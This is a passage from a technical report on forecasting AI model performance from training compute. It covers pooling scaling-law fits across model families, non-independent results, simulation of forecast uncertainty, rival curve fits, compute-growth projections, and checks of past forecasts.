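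All five constants of Hoffmann's formula differed widely between families. However, α and the logarithm of A rose together along a nearly straight line, and so did β and the logarithm of B in most families. Part of this pattern probably arises because A is the value of the size term for a model with one parameter, which is far outside the data. A family with a larger α therefore needs a larger A to give the same loss at ordinary sizes. Centring the formula on a typical size, as the hierarchical model does with x₀, would remove that part of the pattern.

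The team then fixed A and α at values from Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier study and estimated only the other constants for each new model family. For OLMo, an open family, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% using only checkpoints (saved intermediate states) of a 1-billion-parameter model. For Meta's OPT, the error in predicting a 175-billion-parameter model was 37% from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and 15% from a 30-billion-parameter model. The fixed values also failed for a family based on T5, which has a different architecture.

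Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its loss by up to about 4%, so no scaling law can predict loss much more accurately than that. Across all families, assuming the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%. For OPT, borrowing did worse than that over the longest extrapolation.

The results favour partial pooling over fixing α at one borrowed value. A hierarchical model would use data from the other families to stabilise the estimates for a family with only one or two model sizes, while the results from OPT's own models could still move its constants away from the average. Models with architectures as different as T5's should have a separate group or be left out.

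Choshen and colleagues also recommend using intermediate checkpoints, because fits to final losses alone were much less accurate. For OPT and Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens of training cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. Checkpoints from one run share a random seed and a recipe, though, so they are not independent results.

### Results that are not independent

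Dependence can affect whole papers and databases. Mertens and colleagues took most of their models from a public leaderboard, where 770 of the entries descend from 211 base models. Many of the rest are fine-tuned versions with the same compute figure. The team therefore clustered standard errors by developer, which allows errors to be correlated among models from the same developer.

Ho and colleagues (2024) dealt with correlation between models from the same paper in two ways. In their main analysis, they used at most three models from any paper. In a second analysis, they estimated the correlation, which was about 0.45. The doubling time for efficiency was nearly the same in both, at 8.4 months in the main analysis and 8.1 months in the second.

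For estimating an average level, n results with correlation ρ are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ at 0.45, ten models from one paper are worth about two. No number of models from that paper is worth more than 2.2. A slope within the paper suffers less, because an error that all its models share cancels out.

Results can share more than a developer:

- **Training runs.** At least four teams have published exponents from the Chinchilla runs. Averaging those exponents would count one experiment four times, so the runs should enter the pool once.
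- **A test programme.** Every METR time horizon relies on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. A mistake in those estimates affects all developers, and adding more METR results does not reduce it.
- **An estimation method.** If Epoch AI assumed the same utilisation for 20 models, an error in that assumption is one error, not 20.

The hierarchical model can include a separate intercept for each evaluator as well as each developer, but this works only if some developers' models have results from more than one evaluator. If all the results come from one test programme, the fit cannot reveal an error in that programme, and the analyst has to add that uncertainty separately.

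### Checking the fit

To test a pooled fit, the analyst refits it without one source and then predicts that source's results. Leaving out individual models is too easy a test, because other models from the same source stay in the fit. Ding tested shared exponents by leaving out one dataset, estimating the exponent from the rest, and then fitting only the level and floor for the missing dataset. For three of his six model types, the share of variation explained fell by only about 0.01. For ridge regression, a type of linear model, the shared exponent rose to 2.94 when he left out one dataset, on insurance charges.

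The same study shows that a good overall fit is weak evidence for a shared exponent. Across all datasets, a shared exponent explained almost as much variation as separate ones. But when Ding simulated data with the exponents shuffled between datasets, the gap in explained variation was as small or smaller at least 55% of the time. The model fits a separate level and floor for each dataset, and these are flexible enough to hide differences in the exponent.

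Analysts can also leave out a whole group of doubtful figures at once. Mertens and colleagues removed 16 models whose compute estimates came from one website, and their main conclusions held.

Plotting residuals, the gaps between results and the fitted line, can reveal errors in unit conversion. The analyst groups the residuals by how the source counted parameters, whether compute came from operations or chip time, and which version of the test the source used. In a hypothetical fit with a slope of 0.5, if the chip-time rows lie 0.1 below the line on average, their compute is probably too high by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.6. If the residuals in a group rise or fall with model size, the conversion error grows with size and is distorting the slope.

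If each source uses only one convention, the source intercepts will absorb the difference between conventions, and the residuals won't show it. In that case the analyst should plot the intercepts by convention instead.

**Compare slopes within and between families.** The hierarchical model assumes that a source's u_j is unrelated to how much compute it used. If developers with better recipes also train larger models, the fitted slope mixes the return to compute with the quality of the recipe. Splitting compute into two parts exposes the problem:

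y_ij = a + b_w(x_ij − x̄_j) + b_b x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

Here x̄_j is the average of x for source j, b_w is the within-source slope, and b_b is the between-source slope. For ladders A and B above, b_w is 0.50 and b_b is 0.90. A b_b larger than b_w suggests better recipes at larger scale, but classical error can produce the same pattern because it flattens b_w more than b_b. Rerunning the fit on models with well-documented compute helps distinguish the two explanations. The slope b_w is the relevant one for the return to compute with the recipe held fixed, as in Whitfill and colleagues' fit to the Llama and Qwen families.

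The slope may also change with scale. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half, with standard errors of 0.24 and 0.12. Returns to compute may really decline, but the upper half also contains most of the closed models whose compute was estimated by outsiders, and errors in those estimates would flatten its slope. Either way, the overall slope of 0.79 describes neither half well and is unsuitable for analyzing the largest models.

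## Carrying the uncertainty into a forecast

To forecast a future model's performance, the analyst picks a level of compute and reads the outcome off the fitted line. Every earlier step adds some error to the forecast, and the slope's standard error covers only part of it. A realistic range has to allow for six sources of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversion factors | One utilisation of 40%, assumed for every model with a chip-hour figure |
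| Partial reports | "More than 10^25 FLOP" |
| Fitted parameters | A slope of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.15 |
| Form of the curve | A straight line, or one that flattens at high compute |
| Scatter around the curve | Two models with the same compute and very different scores |
| Future compute | Growth of 4 or 6 times a year |

For a straight line with normal errors, a short formula combines most of these sources of uncertainty. Bounds, alternative curves and compute growth that may slow are hard to fit into a formula, so most pooled forecasts need a simulation.

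### The simulation procedure

Each run of the simulation produces one possible version of the table, one possible line and one possible future.

1. Draw the shared conversion factors, such as an assumed utilisation or the link between two versions of a test. Draw each factor once per run and apply it to every row that depends on it.
2. For each row, draw a plausible true value, given the reported figure, its error and any bounds. Fill in missing figures the same way.
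3. Choose a form for the curve, with a stated probability for each candidate.
4. Fit a hierarchical model of that form to the completed table, and draw one set of constants from the range the fit allows. Draw the constants together, because a steeper slope usually goes with a different level.
5. Draw a path for future compute and, if the forecast includes better training methods, a rate of efficiency growth that belongs with the slope from step 4.
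6. Read the outcome off the curve, then add one random deviation for the developer and another for the individual model.
7. Repeat several thousand times and sort the outcomes. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% range.

In step 2, the draws should come from the distribution of the true value, and they have to take the AI model's performance into account, as in multiple imputation. Adding fresh noise to the recorded values instead is an easy mistake. Those values already contain errors, so the extra noise flattens the slope a second time. An analyst who has already fitted a measurement model can use draws from it in place of steps 1, 2 and 4, provided the measurement model has a term for each shared factor.

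Step 5 needs a distribution for efficiency growth, and Tadepalli gets one by turning published intervals into standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.

A simulation with more runs locates the ends of its range more precisely. Kumar and Manning ran their simulation of future model counts 1,000 times. With 1,000 runs, about 50 outcomes fall below the true 5th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 7. Allowing two standard deviations either way, the reported bound could be anywhere from about the 3.6th to the 6.4th percentile. With 10,000 runs, it would be between about the 4.6th and the 5.4th.

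### Shared and independent errors

Suppose each of 20 models has an independent error of 0.3 orders of magnitude in its compute figure. Averaging over the 20 models reduces this error to 0.3/√20, or 0.07. If all 20 figures also rely on one assumed utilisation that could be off by 0.15 orders of magnitude, averaging does not reduce that error. The total error in the average compute is then √(0.07² + 0.15²), or 0.16, and pooling 2,000 such models would lower it only to 0.15.

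A simulation that drew the utilisation separately for each model would treat the 0.15 as another independent error and give √(0.3² + 0.15²)/√20, or 0.075, less than half the right answer.

A factor that all the models share changes only the level of the line. With a slope of 0.8, an error of 0.15 in compute shifts the level by 0.12. This shift cancels out of the forecast if the analyst estimates the future run from chip-hours with the same assumed utilisation, because the error also moves the point at which the analyst reads the line. If the estimate comes from a count of operations, the shift remains. Applying the same draw to the future run handles both cases.

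A factor shared by only some of the pooled results can also change the slope, as happened earlier when one of two ladders had doubled parameter counts.

### A worked forecast

In this invented example, the pooled results are centred at 10^25 FLOP, where models have a time horizon of 10 minutes. The slope is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.15. The line's level at the centre has a standard error of 0.1 orders of magnitude, and individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude. The forecast is for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

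1. Two orders of magnitude of compute add 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, to the logarithm of the horizon. That is a factor of 40, so the central forecast is about 6.6 hours.
2. The slope error grows with distance from the centre, so it contributes 2 × 0.15, or 0.30.
3. Combining it with the other two errors gives √(0.30² + 0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.37.
4. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is 0.62 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4. The range is 1.6 to 27 hours.

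The calculation can add the squares because it measures the level at the centre of the data, where errors in level and slope are nearly unrelated. The next table shows how the range widens with distance.

| Target compute | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 90% range, each way |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, the centre | 0.22 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.27 | Factor of 2.8 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.37 | Factor of 4.1 |
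| 10^28 FLOP | 0.50 | Factor of 6.7 |

These ranges are for a single model. To forecast the average of all models trained with 10^27 FLOP, the analyst leaves out the scatter and gets a factor of 3.3. To forecast the figure METR would publish, the analyst has to add METR's measurement error.

The forecast so far assumes that the future run will use exactly 10^27 FLOP. If that figure is itself uncertain by 0.3 orders of magnitude, it contributes 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, to the forecast's uncertainty, and the total rises to 0.44. The 90% range becomes a factor of 5.4 each way, from 1.2 to 36 hours. If compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and nothing else improves, the horizon grows by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, so the range is equivalent to about 1.5 years of growth each way.

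This also assumes that the line stays straight. If the slope fell to 0.5 beyond the centre, the forecast would drop by 0.6 orders of magnitude, to about 1.7 hours, which is close to the bottom of the first range.

### Curves that fit equally well

The runs in a scaling ladder often don't determine which way the curve bends beyond the data. Both curves in the invented example below have the form L = E + A × (C/10^18)^−γ, and the largest run in the ladder used 10^21 FLOP.

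| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with E = 1.80, A = 1.20, γ = 0.15 | Loss with E = 1.62, A = 1.38, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10^19 | 2.649 | 2.667 |
| 10^20 | 2.401 | 2.414 |
| 10^21 | 2.226 | 2.222 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 1.981 | 1.924 |

Within the ladder, the two losses never differ by more than 0.7%. At 300 times the largest run they differ by 3%. Both curves are nearly flat there, so this small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Reaching a loss of 1.92 takes 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP on the curve with the lower floor and 4.6 × 10^24 on the other, 14 times as much.

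Mlodozeniec and Frei found gaps of the same kind, by factors of 14 to 146, in four real ladders. The ladders include Chinchilla and Llama 3 and have 81 to 149 training runs each. They fitted Hoffmann's five-constant formula to each ladder by searching from 3,125 starting combinations of constants and keeping the best result. Among the constants that fitted at least as well, they then found those that predicted the highest and lowest loss.

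Poor optimisation explains some of the gap. The usual search had stopped at fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. More starting points generally narrowed the range, but 32 did better than 3,125 on the Llama 3 runs. The two researchers found the extreme curves by a local search that could have missed more extreme ones, so the true ranges are at least as wide as the ones they found.

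Mlodozeniec and Frei removed the optimisation problem in a test on synthetic data. They generated ten losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, added 2% noise, and mapped every curve whose fitting error was within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, those curves predicted losses from 0.12 to 0.24. The data came from two power laws joined end to end, with no floor, and the upper one gives a true loss of about 0.045. Every near-best curve was therefore too high by a factor of more than 2.6, probably because fitting the bend pushed up the formula's floor. Step 3 of the simulation draws the functional form separately because including every good fit of one formula doesn't protect the forecast if that formula is wrong.

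Ordinary confidence intervals miss this ambiguity. Fitting programs usually calculate standard errors from how sharply the fit worsens near the best constants, as if the error surface were a symmetrical bowl. In scaling fits, the good constants form a long, curved valley, along which a lower floor can be offset by a smaller exponent. Bootstrapping can also fail if every refit starts in the same place and stops in the same part of the valley, as happened with the original Chinchilla intervals. Neither method tries a different formula.

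These shortcuts cause the problem, and a carefully calculated interval would include the rival curves. With ordinary squared errors, ten points and three constants, a 90% interval should include every curve whose squared error is up to about 50% above the minimum, so two fits whose squared errors are within 1% of each other are both well inside it. The factors of 14 to 146 are gaps between extremes and have no probability attached, so an analyst should not enter them as a 90% range.

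Mlodozeniec and Frei give a method for finding the whole range of predictions from near-best fits. It rewrites the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss at every run in the ladder. Within any box of constants, the lowest and highest corners then give the lowest and highest predicted losses. The method splits the space of constants into smaller and smaller boxes and discards those that cannot contain a near-best fit. For a curve of loss against compute alone, finding each end of the predicted range took under a minute. For the five-constant formula, the method still takes too much computation at the precision that the real ladders need.

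In a pooled forecast, the analyst can fit the hierarchical model with a sampling program, which draws sets of constants in proportion to their probability. Very different sets can fit the data almost equally well, so starting the program from several distant points helps check whether it has covered the full range.

### How fast compute will grow

Most published estimates of compute growth come from Epoch AI, so averaging them would count much of the same data several times. The central estimate, on the November 2026 dashboard, is that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses 19 models with known training durations to estimate how compute would have grown if every run had lasted one year. Growth without longer runs was much slower, and runs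 cannot keep getting longer indefinitely.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes a far wider Epoch AI interval for 2022 to 2024 alone, and warns that most estimates for the largest recent runs are informal and uncertain. The last column below shows each interval as a standard deviation for log10 compute after three years.

| Estimate | Growth per year | 90% interval | After three years |
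|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5 | 4 to 6 | 0.16 |
| Frontier models, 2025 regression | 4.8 | 4.1 to 5.6 | 0.12 |
| The same, with run length fixed at one year | 3.2 | 2.3 to 4.3 | 0.25 |
| Frontier models, 2022 to 2024 only | Not given | 1.5 to 11.8 | 0.82 |

The narrow intervals measure only how well the data determine the past trend, and there are reasons to expect that trend to slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the operating stock. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years, and after that they can grow only about as fast as the stock does.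 Growth in the stock may slow too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

One way to include this is to give each possible trend a probability. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that frontier compute has a 70% chance of continuing to grow fivefold a year and a 30% chance of growing only threefold. After three years the two paths are 0.67 orders of magnitude apart, which gives a standard deviation of 0.31. Combining this with the 0.16 from the first row of the table raises it to 0.34, close to the 0.3 in the worked forecast and twice what the published interval implies.

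The forecast's starting point is also uncertain. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Anyone forecasting in December 2026 therefore has to estimate present compute before projecting future compute.

Investment adds more uncertainty to these projections than chip efficiency or run length. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the uncertainty in chip efficiency and run length at a factor of 3 to 10, and the uncertainty in 2030 investment at about 300. Its lowest and highest scenarios for the largest cluster, $30 billion and $1 trillion, differ by a factor of only 33, but that is still more than for chip efficiency or run length. The report also adds up the electricity that all the projected runs would need. The first totals were implausibly high,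 so Epoch AI cut its median 2030 investment from about $300 billion to $200 billion. A simulation benefits from the same check, because random draws can easily combine into a future that needs more power or chips than the world could supply.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues used the relation between time horizon, compute and algorithms from the start of this report to work out what a slowdown would do. They add an assumption that algorithms improve only because researchers run experiments, which also take compute:

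dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and X is the compute spent on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find faster (this β is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann's formula). If X grows steadily, A ends up growing at λ/β times the rate of X. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute. Growth in time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute:

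future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. This result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. With the earlier figures, a slope of 0.45 and yearly growth of 0.70 in compute and 0.54 in algorithms, the horizon grows by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and doubles about every 6.5 months. Halving only compute growth lowers horizon growth to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year and lengthens the doubling time to 9 months. If algorithmic progress halves too, horizon growth falls to 0.28 and the doubling time rises to 13 months. Allowing for the contribution of human researchers changes the result less. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45%.

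The compute path is based on OpenAI alone. The company's research compute from 2018 to 2025 is estimated mostly from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and the path to 2030 follows the company's own projections, as reported in the press. After that, compute is assumed to keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. The resulting growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Curve of log horizon against log compute | Delay compared with the old trend |
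|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Straight | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | Straight | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | Straight | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Flattening | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. In a hypothetical case, the horizon grows by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year for three years and by 0.28 a year after that. Compared with no slowdown, a milestone three orders of magnitude away arrives 2.4 years later, and one four orders away arrives 4.1 years later.

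The shape of the curve is the weakest part of the forecast. The straight and flattening versions both fit the 30 points from the Llama and Qwen families well, but choosing between them changes the delay for one-week tasks from 2 years to 7. A range that covered only the error in the slope would leave out most of that difference.

Proportional growth also rules out progress that speeds up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until AI systems can accelerate research enough to overcome a shortage of compute. METR's 2026 estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, without faster growth in compute. If that estimate is right, it is hard to reconcile with the model. A similar break came earlier, when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen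 by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In the simulation, proportional growth is best treated as one of several possible links between compute and algorithms, with a probability attached.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

The best test so far is a forecast of loss by Marin, an open project that trains language models. Marin trained a series of increasingly large models, called Delphi, with a single recipe and registered its forecast for the largest run in advance. That run used 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times as much as the largest run used to make the forecast. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin's page for one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

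An error of 0.2% in loss is small even after conversion to compute. At a loss of 2.0 nats, where the Chinchilla curve has a slope of −0.016, it corresponds to about 13% in compute. The two invented curves in the earlier table differ by 2.3% at 10^23 FLOP, so one run of that size would easily be enough to distinguish them.

Delphi is also one of the four ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined. Marin's fit gave an accurate forecast, but the smaller runs alone did not rule out fits that gave very different ones. Delphi was an unusually easy test, because one team used the same recipe and text mixture throughout and knew exactly how much compute the target run would take. A pooled forecast has none of these advantages.

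Marin forecasts benchmark scores with a technique that is useful for small ladders. Below about 10^21 FLOP, accuracy stays close to guessing even as models assign steadily higher probabilities to the right answers. Marin therefore fits those probabilities against compute, then uses other developers' models to convert the predicted probabilities into accuracy.

Forecasts that depend on other developers' compute are much harder to score. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning gave a 90% range of 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and 3 to 11 above 10^26. The 33 entries on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are compatible with the forecast, but some entries have no compute figure, so the count is partly a matter of judgement.

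The two researchers also tested their model on past data, and all 24 counts from 2020 to 2023 fell inside the simulated 90% ranges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. In four of the 24 comparisons, both ends of the range and the true count were zero. Accurate 90% ranges would also miss about two of the other 20.

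A fairer test of a pooled forecast would hide the later data from the start.

1. Choose a past date and keep only what sources had published by then, in the versions that existed at the time. METR's corrected time horizons, for example, would not be available for a test set in 2025.
2. Repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of curves and their probabilities.
3. Forecast the results that came out later and record how many fall within the 90% range.
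4. Do the same for several dates, and compare the errors with those of a simple trend of performance against time.

If the ranges are accurate and the forecasts are independent, there is only a 7% chance that three or more out of ten will miss. Forecasts made from overlapping data tend to miss together, so the analyst needs more of them to reach the same confidence. If the pooled forecast does no better than the simple trend, including the compute figures took extra work and did not improve accuracy.

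### What to publish

Other people can recompute a forecast only if the analyst publishes its ingredients as well as its range.

- **The question.** This includes the measure and its version, the success rate, the date, and whose published result will settle it. In the worked forecast, about a fifth of the simulated horizons are above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable, so the analyst should say in advance how a result of "above 16 hours" will count.
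- **The table.** Besides the columns already described, each row lists the shared factors it depends on. The analyst also gives the date of the last change to the data.
- **The model.** Readers need the formulas, the priors, the probability of each form, the code, and the random seed and starting points.
- **The draws.** A file with one row per run should hold the constants, the shared factors, the compute path and the outcome.

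Published projects already supply some of these. Marin released the models, the data behind each chart with links to the training logs, and programs that rebuild the training text. Whitfill and colleagues put their model in a web tool that accepts any compute path, in FLOP or dollars, and Epoch AI offers an interactive version of its projections.

The forecast should also appear in two parts, one for performance at a given level of compute and one for compute by a given date. If the run in the worked forecast uses 10^26.5 FLOP and the model has a time horizon of 3 hours, the result will be less than half the central forecast of 6.6 hours. With the scaling line published separately, readers can calculate that it predicts 2.6 hours at that compute, so the error was in the compute forecast rather than the scaling law.
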